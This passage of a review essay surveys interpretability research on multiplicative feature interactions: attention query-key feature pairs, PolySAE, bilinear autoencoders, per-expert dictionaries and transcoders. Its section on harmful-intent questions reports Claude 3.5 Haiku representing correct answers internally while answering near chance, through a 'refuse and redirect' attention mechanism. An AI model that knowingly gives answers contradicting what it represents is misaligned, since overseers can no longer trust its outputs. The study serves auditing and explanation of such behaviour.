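Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, recover the missing part with some algebra. Write W for QᵀK/√d, so that the score is xₜᵀ W xₛ, and use an SAE to split both vectors into a constant c, a sum of active features and a reconstruction error:

xₜ = c + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ + ε and xₛ = c + Σⱼ z′ⱼ dⱼ + ε′.

Multiplying out gives

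score(t, s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ z′ⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ) + Σᵢ zᵢ (dᵢᵀ W c) + Σⱼ z′ⱼ (cᵀ W dⱼ) + cᵀ W c + terms containing ε or ε′.

The first sum has one term for each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature. The next three terms involve the constant, or bias, on one side or both. The full sum is exact if we treat the rescaling of the stream as fixed.

For example, given a similar prompt that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", Haiku completes it with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two pairs of features that contribute to the attention from the second "Mary" to "Sue". The table uses these features with invented numbers and assumes no reconstruction error. For each pair, the third factor is the coefficient dᵢᵀ W dⱼ.

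| Query side, at "Mary" | Key: "token after Mary" (1.5) | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" (2) | Key bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.3 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 1.5 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −0.1 |
| Query bias | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The entries add up to a score of 6.0. Removing the key feature "name of an aunt or uncle" lowers the score by 0.4 + 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.5. If the query feature of the same name were absent, the same removal would lower the score by 0.9. The difference of 1.6 is the interaction effect of the two features and appears in the table as a single entry.

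The last column has no influence on where the head attends. Its entries don't depend on which features are active at the key position, so they add the same 0.4 to the score of every position, and the softmax cancels anything that all positions share. (This ignores differences in rescaling between positions.)

The coefficients depend only on the weights, so researchers can compute them once and reuse them on any prompt. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) does this for the features of a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, and finds the interactions "quite sparse". *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) projects SAE features through the next layer's query and key matrices and finds that features take part in attention most at the middle layers. With rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order, the coefficients also vary with the distance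 between the two tokens.

Even so, the tables are large. With 100 active features on each side, plus a bias and an error, each head has 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms for each pair of positions. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the largest.

Kamath and colleagues also need to know which heads to examine. Two features several layers apart can influence each other through many chains of heads. With 32 heads per layer and the option of skipping a layer, five layers allow about 39 million chains. To avoid tracing these chains, they place an SAE at every layer, so that each edge in the graph crosses only one layer, and then calculate each head's share of the edge. With this method, edges through an MLP are no longer linear, because no transcoder replaces the MLP, and the graph may be more specific to its prompt.

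### Aunts, antonyms and bananas

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the feature pairs show that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads have already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name. In those earlier heads, a query feature for first names interacts with a key feature for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr."

Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the keys of selected heads, leaving the values those heads copied unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. A graph with frozen attention cannot represent this intervention, which directly changes only the attention scores.

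The intervention had to cover roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending, which would make any single head look less important than it is.

Another prompt is a request in French for the opposite of "petit" (small). The old graph showed that features for "small" fed into features for "large", but not what caused the reversal. The attention scores of the heads responsible depend on query features for "opposite". When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these query features, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" (large) and began to predict "petit" and its synonyms. Suppressing key features for adjectives had a similar but weaker effect.

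For the multiple-choice question, the heads respond to "correct answer" features on the key side. The query bias makes them generally tend to attend to correct answers, and a query feature indicating that a multiple-choice answer is needed strengthens that tendency. Weakening the "correct answer" features on one option and strengthening them on another supported this account. The analysis could not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because reconstruction errors hid the inputs to the "correct answer" features.

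In the clearest case of multiplication, Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another set does so when they clash. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the score in the first set and lowers it in the second, while "red" and "banana" does the reverse. They had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

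These are the two halves of the friendly-remark example, one detecting agreement and the other disagreement. The weights show the same division, since the eigenvalues of W tend to be positive in the agreement heads and negative in the disagreement heads. If W were the identity matrix, the score would be xₜ · xₛ, which is high when the features at the two positions match, while minus the identity would give a high score when they don't.

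Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. These heads also seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. In the frozen graph, fairly similar features on "banana" led to "plausible properties" in one prompt and "discordant statements" in the other, and the graph did not show why.

### Wrong answers to users with harmful intentions

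In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to behaviour that matters for safety. They wrote 129 two-option questions and paired each with a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 correctly without these statements, but only 62 (48.1%) with them.

Guessing would score about 50%, and a model that reliably withheld the right answer would score close to zero. Across the whole set, the statements therefore made the model's answers uninformative rather than reversing them.

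The model still seemed to represent the correct answers internally. In 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was more active on the correct option than on the incorrect one. A probe for the answer the model represents internally would therefore have worked well on these questions, even though the model answered them no better than chance. The heads that normally select the answer were often attending to the wrong option, so the errors did not come from a later layer overturning a correct choice.

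Goel and colleagues traced the interference to a query feature that they call "refuse and redirect". In ordinary conversations, it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It interacts with key features that detect harm, and lowers the attention score wherever those are active. They had expected it to interact with the "correct answer" features, but that interaction was negligible.

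Some invented numbers show how this can change the answer. Let the need for an answer contribute +2 to the score of the correct option and 0 to that of the incorrect one. Let harm detection have a strength of 2 on the correct option, which contains the dangerous information, and 0.5 on the other. If the refusal feature has strength r and its coefficient with harm detection is −1, the scores are

correct: 2 − 2r and incorrect: −0.5r.

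The correct option leads 2 to 0 at r = 0 but trails −2 to −1 at r = 2, even though the "correct answer" feature and its interaction with the query are the same in both cases.

Steering against the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93% (120 questions correct). Steering only the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention. The size of the interaction is weaker evidence. It was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean for 1,000 random feature pairs. If such values were normally distributed, about three in 10,000 pairs would be at least that negative by chance.

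The key side is less well understood. Making the incorrect option look more harmful raised accuracy to 81%, as the formula predicts. The formula also predicts that removing harm detection from the correct option would restore the right answer, since the scores at r = 2 would then be 2 and −1. In the experiment, it did not do so consistently. Goel and colleagues suggest that harm detection may be spread over several features and layers. They also found that the SAE-like dictionary's reconstruction errors interact with the refusal feature in ways they haven't characterised.

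Both parts of this context-dependent behaviour are ordinary linear features. A dictionary of fixed directions had already separated them, and adding a fixed vector undid most of the effect. A list of active features omits the negative coefficient between the two, and that coefficient explains why a model that represents the right answer selects the wrong one.

Goel and colleagues already knew about the behaviour from the model's answers, so the study tests explanation more than detection. But they also used the coefficients to search for other features that interact negatively with "refuse and redirect", and found one for users who list medical symptoms. Haiku usually declines to diagnose such users and refers them to a doctor. An auditor could search the same way for conditions that nobody had thought to test. The base model answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements,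 but it isn't clear whether the later training that made it an assistant created the mechanism or only extended it to these questions.

### Competition and general rules

A table of feature pairs explains the score of one position, but the softmax makes that position's share of attention depend on the scores of all the others too. Suppose a head gives a score of 8 to positions of type A, 4 to type B and 0 to everything else. In a context with one B and one other position, B gets 98% of the attention. Adding an A reduces B's share to 2%, although every entry in B's table is unchanged. The head therefore attends mostly to A if there is one, and otherwise to B.

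Kamath and colleagues can compute the tables for competing positions but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) say they would still miss rules of this kind because they study one pair of positions at a time. How often models use such rules is an open question.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the competition directly. The method uses a singular value decomposition to split each head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions and lists what every earlier component writes along each direction. It then removes the most influential contributions one at a time, recomputing the softmax over all positions, until the attention weight falls below a threshold.

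On sentences where Gemma-2 2B must work out which of two people receives something, this reduced the average circuit from 7,086 connections to 215. Part of the reduction comes from the finer division of contributions, not from the softmax. In an automated test, 63% of the contributions counted as interpretable in GPT-2 Small but only 31% in the larger Gemma model. The test is lenient, since a description passes if it fits the strongest examples significantly more often than random ones.

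Explaining single prompts can also suggest the wrong general rule. Luger and colleagues studied a head that joins the two tokens of a year. In 1776, for example, it attends from "776" to "1". The feature pairs on individual prompts suggested that it would do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The attention patterns had not revealed this limit either.

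The head that selects multiple-choice answers raises the opposite problem, because many feature pairs may share one rule. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text are multiple-choice questions, and it also acts in sentiment classification and dialogue, with different features each time. In each case it seems to match "content marked as relevant" with "about to produce that content". Features that are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream end up close together in the head's key space, so a list of separate pairs would hide what they have in common. Luger and colleagues think the head has a single function, but they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

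### Finding query and key features directly

SAEs learn to reconstruct the residual stream, so their features may not be the ones that attention uses. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do without a dictionary. They choose a property, collect pairs of queries q and keys k in which it matches and pairs in which it doesn't, and subtract the averages:

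ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match].

Suppose q = (a, b) and k = (a′, b′), where every entry is +1 or −1, and the property is whether a′ equals a. The average of a · a′ is 1 over the matching pairs and −1 over the non-matching pairs, so the top-left entry of ΔC is 2. The other entries cancel as long as b′ is the same in both sets of pairs. A singular value decomposition of ΔC gives the directions that represent the property in the queries and keys, and the number of large singular values shows how many dimensions the property takes up.

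In small attention heads trained on a task with known variables, the method found the right number of dimensions when the head had room for all the variables, but failed when the head had to store them in superposition.

They then applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-4B. In heads that pick out the members of a category from a list, each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, took up one dimension. Swapping the key components in this five-dimensional space between a fruit and an animal moved far more attention from one to the other than swapping random components did. The swap didn't move all of the attention, so these heads must use other features as well.

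A second experiment used prompts that place nine objects in labelled boxes and then ask which box holds the jam. The heads' attention to the correct box depended partly on the object's position in the list, which took up two or three dimensions, and partly on its identity, which took up nine or ten. Swapping either set of components moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. The researchers could also split each score into parts due to position and identity, plus an unexplained remainder. An auditor can tell from the remainder that something is missing, but can only use the method to identify properties that someone has chosen in advance.

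Dictionaries trained on queries and keys could remove that requirement. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains one dictionary for queries and one for keys, in three layers of GPT-2 Small, to reproduce the attention pattern rather than the query and key vectors. Much of the variation in these vectors affects only scores that are too low to matter after the softmax, so reconstructing it would waste capacity. A second training step removes feature pairs that aren't needed to reproduce the pattern. Of about 69 million possible combinations of query feature, key feature and head, between 25,000 and 51,000 remained, and the reconstructed patterns were still accurate.

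That makes the interactions look sparser than they are, because 80% to 95% of the dictionary features had died, meaning they never became active, and removing a pair that includes a dead feature has no effect. Among the live features, training removed 80% to 90% of pairs. Many of the surviving features and pairs were hard to interpret.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried a stricter form, in which each query feature interacts with exactly one key feature. With one direction on each side, they could not closely match the attention patterns of an Anthropic model while keeping few features active. About a thousand features for repeating earlier text accounted for nearly all of the match they achieved, and adding more features did not help. They suspect that attention can't be reduced to a reasonable number of such pairs, and have moved on to features with several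 dimensions on each side. They also found signs that single attention features are spread over several heads. When they required each feature in a related model to use only one head, the model needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy.

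## Dictionaries that add compared with dictionaries that multiply or route

The studies of attention kept ordinary SAE features and used the model's weights to work out which pairs interact. Another approach is to build the products into the dictionary. If multiplication makes additive dictionaries a poor fit, a dictionary with product terms should do better than an additive one of similar size. In a mixture-of-experts model, a dictionary whose entries depend on which experts ran should also do better than the additive one.

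An additive dictionary can still represent a product y = c · s once a layer has computed it and written the result along its own direction, because an SAE can then give y its own entry. But the SAE needs a separate entry for every combination that matters, and the entry doesn't show what was combined. The comparisons are therefore mostly about how many entries a dictionary needs and how well they explain the product, and less about what the dictionary can represent.

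### Products in the decoder

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, left the SAE's encoder alone and added products to its reconstruction:

x ≈ c + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢⱼ zᵢ zⱼ pᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σᵢⱼₖ zᵢ zⱼ zₖ qᵢⱼₖ.

The first two terms are an ordinary SAE. The third adds a vector pᵢⱼ for each pair of active features, the fourth does the same for triples, and training sets the two strengths λ₂ and λ₃. Raising zᵢ now has an effect that depends on which other features are active. (The sums include i = j, so a feature can also contribute in proportion to its own square, which isn't an interaction with anything.)

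With 16,384 features there are 134 million pairs, too many to store a vector for each. PolySAE compresses the feature activations to a short list of numbers (typically 64), squares and cubes those numbers, and maps the results back into the residual stream. Every pair's vector is therefore a mixture of the same 64 directions. For GPT-2 Small, this adds about 3% to the SAE's parameters.

The paper's main example is "Starbucks". When that name ends a passage about coffee, two PolySAE features are active, one for *star* and *stars* and one for *coffee* and *tea*, and the vector for that pair adds the brand meaning. An additive dictionary with only those two features would give the same reconstruction here as for a text about drinking coffee under the stars. It could have a separate Starbucks feature, but would then lose the connection with coffee. The ordinary SAE in the comparison instead activated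 a feature for *Apple* and *Google*.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAEs with ordinary SAEs on one layer of each of four language models, using three rules for choosing the 64 active features per token. They trained classifiers for six tasks, such as recognising a text's language or a person's profession, giving each classifier only the feature that differed most between the classes. On average, F1 was about 8 percentage points higher with PolySAE features than with ordinary SAE features.

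They also report how much F1 rises when a classifier gets five features instead of one, so one can work out the lead in both cases. The table averages over the three rules:

| Model | PolySAE's lead with one feature | Lead with five features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Pythia-410M | 9.5 points | 9.0 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8.5 points | 8.7 points |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.3 points | 0.3 points |

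On GPT-2 Small, much of the advantage comes from PolySAE concentrating in one feature what an SAE spreads over several. Gemma-2-2B gained least, and it is the only one of the four models with gated neurons. The models also differ in size, training data and the layer tested, so four cases can't show why Gemma-2-2B gained least. But if PolySAE helped by capturing the products that gated neurons compute, one would expect Gemma-2-2B to have gained most.

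The product terms didn't improve reconstruction either. PolySAE's squared error was higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, equal in two and lower in three, and the language models predicted text about equally well from both kinds of reconstruction. This is surprising, because a decoder that can set λ₂ and λ₃ to zero is at least as flexible as an additive one. If products of features made up much of what SAEs fail to reconstruct, the error should have fallen noticeably.

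The rise in F1 could come from the product terms, the new way of writing the linear part, or both. In an ablation on GPT-2 Small, requiring the compression to use perpendicular directions raised F1 from 75.0 to 77.9 and error from 0.53 to 0.55, but every decoder in that ablation had product terms. A decoder with the same compression and constraint, but with λ₂ and λ₃ fixed at zero, would show how much each contributes.

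Koromilas and colleagues also checked whether the interaction terms merely record which features tend to occur together. The length of each pair's vector had a correlation of 0.06 with the number of tokens on which both features were active. This rules out co-occurrence as the explanation, although random interaction weights would also have a correlation near zero. In an ordinary SAE, the same kind of count had a correlation of 0.82 with the covariance of the activations. The contrast with 0.82 is less informative, because the covariance of two sparse features largely measures how often they are active together.

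To test whether the interactions are meaningful, a language model rated 70,000 of the 292,361 pairs with non-negligible strength. It gave 8,550 pairs, or 12%, a score above 0.9 for matching the concept that the two features suggest. The rate for randomly paired features would be the natural comparison, since a language model given "coffee" and "star" can produce a compound without using any information from the weights.

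A steering test showed that the features have causal effects, but it didn't use the products. For 27 compound concepts, the researchers added the sum of two fixed feature directions, dᵢ + dⱼ, to the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. With the features for Canada and oil, the PolySAE directions led the model to write about the Keystone XL pipeline, while the ordinary SAE's directions led it to write about the Trans Mountain pipeline. PolySAE did better on 21 of the 27 concepts. Because the two directions were only added, any combining of the concepts beyond that sum happened in the model's later layers.

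### What a larger additive dictionary could do

The SAEs in these comparisons had at most 16,384 features. If 12% of all 292,361 interactions are meaningful, there are about 35,000 compounds. An additive dictionary could add an entry for each and still have only about 52,000 features, while released dictionaries often have 262,144. Koromilas and colleagues accept that a large enough SAE could learn both the parts and the compounds and would reconstruct well, but they object that one couldn't trace a compound back to its parts.

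Shabalin and Piotrowski provide some evidence about dictionary size, although they studied transcoders rather than SAEs. They took 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", and looked for the feature that best detected each one. They then checked whether the text that activated this feature most strongly contained the phrase. It did in 75.6% of cases for a 262,144-feature transcoder on Gemma 3 4B, and in none for the model's own neurons, which multiply. Having many separate entries therefore helped more than multiplying, even though products might be expected to help detect a phrase, which is a conjunction of two words.

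Size alone wasn't enough. On Qwen3-4B, a transcoder of the same size reached only 2.6%, and one whose training objective also rewards small subsets of the dictionary reached 21.7%.

The neurons still detected the phrases well by the usual measure, with an average AUC of 0.988 (1 is perfect). A probe can evidently score almost perfectly using a neuron even when the examples that activate it most strongly never contain the phrase. This is also a reason to be cautious about PolySAE's higher F1.

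Another drawback of a larger dictionary is that much of it may be arbitrary. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer, with the two in each pair differing only in their random starting point. As they increased the size from 32,000 features to a million, the number of features that recurred in the other run rose only from 9,800 to 22,000. The other 98% of the features in the million-feature dictionary did not recur.

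### Features that are quadratic themselves

PolySAE detects each feature with one linear reading and multiplies afterwards. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, put the multiplication into the detection instead. Each feature's activation is a quadratic function of the stream,

zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx,

where Wᵢ is a symmetric matrix. The autoencoder doesn't rebuild x. It rebuilds xxᵀ, the table of all products of two coordinates. For x = (3, 2), the entries are 9, 6, 6 and 4. The *quadratic representation hypothesis* is that a few matrices from a fixed dictionary add up to this table:

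xxᵀ = Σᵢ zᵢWᵢ, with most zᵢ equal to zero.

Dooms and colleagues adopt this as a working assumption without claiming that language models satisfy it. It makes x and −x indistinguishable, since they have the same table. That saves a feature when the model stores something and its opposite along one line, but discards information when the sign matters.

In exchange, the features can have more varied shapes. With two directions w₁ and w₂ and a threshold τ, the boundaries in the plane of those directions are as follows:

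| Feature | Active when | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE feature | w₁ · x > τ | one straight line |
| One square ("atomic") | (w₁ · x)² > τ | two parallel lines |
| Sum of squares | (w₁ · x)² + (w₂ · x)² > τ | an ellipse |
| Difference of squares | (w₁ · x)² − (w₂ · x)² > τ | a hyperbola |

A feature that mixes a few squares is a *composite*. In the friendly-remark example, c · s is the difference between the squares of (c + s)/2 and (c − s)/2, so one composite feature can separate friendly remarks from unfriendly ones before the model has computed the product. No linear reading can do this. The risk is that a quadratic feature can also detect a combination that the model never computes.

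A composite feature also suits the circle of weekdays. The sum of the squares of the two coordinates is the same for all seven days, so one feature detects weekdays as a group, and the position in its plane gives the day. An ordinary SAE would need several features to cover the circle.

The paper argues that quadratic features are far more selective than linear ones in high dimensions. For random vectors of length 1 in 1,024 dimensions and a threshold of τ = ½, the squared reading exceeds the threshold about 10⁹⁰ times less often than the linear reading. (The paper gives 10⁵⁶, which matches a Gaussian approximation that is inaccurate for readings this large.) But (w · x)² > ½ requires |w · x| to exceed about 0.71, while w · x > ½ requires a reading above only 0.5. With a threshold of 0.71, the linear feature would be more selective than the quadratic one, because it accepts only one sign.

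Dooms and colleagues trained three versions on every second layer of the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. The atomic version, which has one square per feature, had the highest reconstruction error. The composite version had a lower error, and an unrestricted quadratic version had the lowest. Each version includes the previous one as a special case, so one would expect this order almost regardless of what the model represents.

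Atomic features can also do badly when an activation is just a sum of features. Suppose x is the sum of two perpendicular feature directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that every entry of xxᵀ is 1. The outer product of each feature with itself fills only one diagonal entry, so the dictionary needs another feature for the combination to fill the two off-diagonal entries. An ordinary SAE describes the same activation exactly with two features, so a poor atomic reconstruction isn't evidence against addition.

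In one layer the researchers examined closely, five dimensions captured most of each composite feature, while the unrestricted features used nearly all the available dimensions, so features were compact only when training forced them to be. Some of the composite features look meaningful. One covers references to the United States, with small clusters for the separate tokens of "U.S.", and another has opposite signs for "in" before a time and "in" before a place.

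The individual features also depended on the sparsity penalty used in training. Autoencoders that differed only in the strength of this penalty shared 15% to 50% of their features, though the spaces those features spanned agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues leave ablations and probing to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the model uses these shapes or whether they reveal anything about behaviour that linear features don't.

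### A separate dictionary for each expert

For conditional computation the obvious remedy is a dictionary that switches when the model does. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, built one for layer 15 of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which sends each token to 8 of 128 experts. Every expert e has its own small dictionary of 512 features, which is used only when the router selects that expert:

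ŷₑ = Dₑ · Top4(ReLU(Eₑ yₑ + bₑ)).

Here yₑ is the expert's output, Eₑ and Dₑ are the encoder and decoder for that expert, and Top4 keeps the four largest activations. Within an expert, the reconstruction is an ordinary sum. Across the eight selected experts, up to 32 of the 4,096 available features are active for each token. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced yₑ on the right side of the equation with the layer's input, making the dictionary a transcoder that predicts each expert's output.

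Such a dictionary could look better simply because it stores more features, or because each token has fewer to choose from. Bistras and Johnson therefore trained three controls. Two of them choose the dictionary by the expert's rank on the token (highest router weight, second highest and so on) and ignore which expert it is. The third has a dictionary for every expert but reshuffles the assignment for each new sequence of text. The last two columns give the share of the variance in the experts' weighted outputs that each dictionary explained:

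| Dictionary chosen by | Features stored | Candidates per token | Reconstruction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Rank, wide | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Rank, narrow | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Shuffled expert | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

The most demanding comparison is with the wide rank dictionary, which has the same number of parameters as the expert dictionaries. The expert dictionaries lead in reconstruction by 0.038, with a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.040. This lead is small but consistent, since the worst of their three training runs beat the best run of every control. Their large lead over the shuffled version is weaker evidence, because each shuffled dictionary had to serve every expert and the shuffled version had no information about which of the eight experts to predict in the prediction task.

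Some of the lead may come simply from the number of dimensions involved. An expert computes its output by multiplying 704 neuron activations by a fixed matrix, so its outputs lie in a space of at most 704 dimensions, a quarter of the stream's 2,816. The expert's identity therefore determines this space before the dictionary is trained. A random direction within 704 dimensions captures 1/704 of a vector's squared length on average, compared with 1/2,816 for a random direction in the full stream. The expert's dictionary would therefore start with a fourfold advantage even if the outputs had no meaningful structure. Bistras and Johnson haven't measured how much of the 0.038 this explains.

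The comparison also leaves out the dictionary most people would use, an SAE trained on the layer's total output. All four layouts receive each expert's output separately. The experiment therefore shows that organising a dictionary by expert works well, but not that an ordinary SAE misses anything.

Training was also short, at ten million tokens, and a wide dictionary might need longer. But it showed no sign of catching up, as the expert dictionaries' lead in reconstruction grew from 0.028 after two million tokens to 0.037 after five million and 0.038 at the end. The design could favour the expert dictionaries, because the researchers consulted the evaluation text while developing the method and knew the results for those dictionaries before they trained the controls. They also measured only explained variance, in one layer of one model, and did not test whether the features make sense to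 people or preserve the model's predictions. The expert dictionaries would be a natural way to test RouterInterp's claim that each expert serves many narrow subjects.

One experiment that Bistras and Johnson list as future work would keep only the four neurons that contribute most to each expert's output. It needs no dictionary training. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran much the same test on dense models.

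### Pruned neurons and transcoders

A gated MLP is already a dictionary that multiplies, with its neurons as the entries. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the 32 to 128 strongest activations on each token, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features. They compared these pruned neurons with released transcoders on reconstruction error and KL divergence. Reconstruction error measures how far the replacement's output is from the real layer's output, and KL divergence measures how much the whole model's predictions change when the replacement takes the layer's place.

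Without any adjustment, the pruned neurons did badly at both reconstructing the layer's output and preserving the model's predictions. On Gemma 3 4B, their reconstruction error was larger than that from always predicting the layer's average output. The researchers then trained one linear map to correct the pruned output. With this map, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did, though their reconstruction error was still substantially higher. The result held across the models tested. Adding a second linear map, directly from the layer's input, narrowed or closed the gap in reconstruction but did not improve the predictions.

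The two measures can disagree because the model doesn't use every part of a layer's output equally. At the final layer, for example, even a large error has no effect on the odds between two words if it is perpendicular to u₁ − u₀. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves only reconstruction.

The comparison favored the neurons, though. Training adjusted their linear map to reduce KL divergence as well as reconstruction error, while a standard transcoder learns only to reconstruct sparsely. A transcoder with the same trained map would be a fairer comparison. Pruning also requires computing the layer's real gate and up readings to find the strongest activations, so the pruned neurons' products are exact from the start. And because all the models tested have gated neurons, the results can't show whether the neurons did better because they multiply or because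 they are the model's own parts.

On other tests the results were mixed. In every model, a probe on one neuron did at least as well as a probe on one transcoder feature, on average across 113 classification tasks. In another test, a language model had to use examples to match a text to one of two features. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when all the texts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the texts came from the whole range of activations.

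### Features that recur and match the layer's derivative

Many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron. They use the sum or difference of the gate and up weights as the neuron's input direction. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, 8.9% of a transcoder's features were neuron features, but they accounted for 63.8% of all activations. In the 27-billion-parameter version, they accounted for 82.8%. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers.

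Neuron features also recurred more reliably when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different starting point. They made up 78% of the 9,800 recurring features in the 32,000-feature transcoder and 48% of those in the million-feature version. The claim that all stable transcoder features are neurons fails much more clearly for another common type of transcoder, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. With 262,000 features, it had 67,000 that recurred but only 13,000 that matched a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for the rest.

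Their other test concerns the layer's local derivative, or how the output responds to a small change in the input. It is the most directly relevant test for multiplication, because a transcoder can get a product's value right and its derivative wrong. For example, a neuron might compute g · u while a transcoder feature computes ReLU(g + u − 1). If g is 1 on every text in the training data and u is never negative, the two always agree on that data. But if u is 3 and g rises from 1 to 2, the neuron's output goes from 3 to 6, while the transcoder feature's goes only from 3 to 4.

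For the whole layer, the derivative is a matrix with one column per input coordinate and one row per output coordinate. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the real matrix and the transcoder's was about 0.3. The neuron features alone gave the same figure, and all the other features together gave about 0.05. A similarity of 0.3 means the transcoder's matrix, even after the best rescaling, accounts for only 9% of the real matrix's squared norm. Pruned neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher in late layers, partly by construction, since the layer's derivative is the sum of its neurons' derivatives.

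This result is serious for attribution graphs, which rely on a transcoder's connections to predict how a change will spread. But the matrix covers changes in every direction of the stream, including many that ordinary text rarely produces, so a transcoder could match it poorly overall and still respond correctly to the changes that matter. The researchers did not compare responses to larger interventions.

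A toy example in the Transformer Circuits Thread shows how a transcoder can fit a model well but get its mechanism wrong, even without multiplicative interactions. The model computes an absolute value, and the training data repeats one point p many times. The transcoder learns a feature that fires on p and outputs p, although the model does nothing special with that point.

Giving a replacement layer the right kind of multiplication isn't enough to recover the original computation when the replacement is trained only for reconstruction. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained gated MLPs to imitate one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The largest student had the same form and the same number of neurons (10,240) as the original. It left only 2.3% of the variance unexplained, but just 72.6% of the original neurons had a close match in the student. A student with an eighth of the neurons still explained about 85%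 of the variance, but it had close matches for only 0.9% of the original neurons.

They also examined how Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers, using 87 transcoder features that write to the part of the stream where the model represents the sum. Removing the 63 that matched neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so the researchers regard them as artefacts of training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, when it would have stayed near 75% if the effects were additive. The 24 features evidently matter once the others are gone. This interaction effect could arise without a gate, perhaps because the model can tolerate some damage before its answers change.

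In a transcoder for a mixture-of-experts layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, only 25.6% of the layer's 131,584 neurons had a matching feature, compared with 93% for a large transcoder on a dense layer of Gemma 3 4B. The dense layer has about a thirteenth as many neurons, so the number of features per neuron, rather than routing, may explain the difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders on mixture-of-experts models and suggest working with the neurons instead.

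### One linear map for all contexts

A recent result on the J-lens suggests that separate descriptions for separate contexts may add little. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens uses one averaged linear map for all the later layers, so if those layers treated the same direction very differently in different kinds of text, several maps should work better.

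Ayonrinde and Lindsey had what they needed to build such a lens, since their J++ lens starts with a separate map for each cluster of activations. But it ends up with one map per layer, and it improved on the J-lens mostly by discarding poor clusters. Noisy data seems to have hurt the J-lens's original average more than differences between contexts did.

The evidence is only suggestive. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, and the new lens included other improvements, so the gain isn't due to the clustering alone. One of these improvements came from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, which changed how the derivatives pass backwards through the network and produced far fewer incoherent words from early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also wanted a direct replacement for the J-lens, which a single map provides whether or not several maps would be more accurate.

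Discarding a cluster can also hide a real difference. Suppose later layers compute c · s, and one cluster contains the texts with c = +1 and another those with c = −1. A weight of 1 on the first cluster's map and 0 on the second's gives a clear reading that is correct for the first cluster and reversed for the second. If the evaluation contains mostly texts from the first cluster, the score improves. A rare context might not get its own cluster, because the clustering groups activations by overall similarity. A more direct test would compare the original lens with one that switches maps between clusters, using texts where the same direction has opposite effects.

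## Tests of whether probes and dictionaries miss context-dependent behaviour

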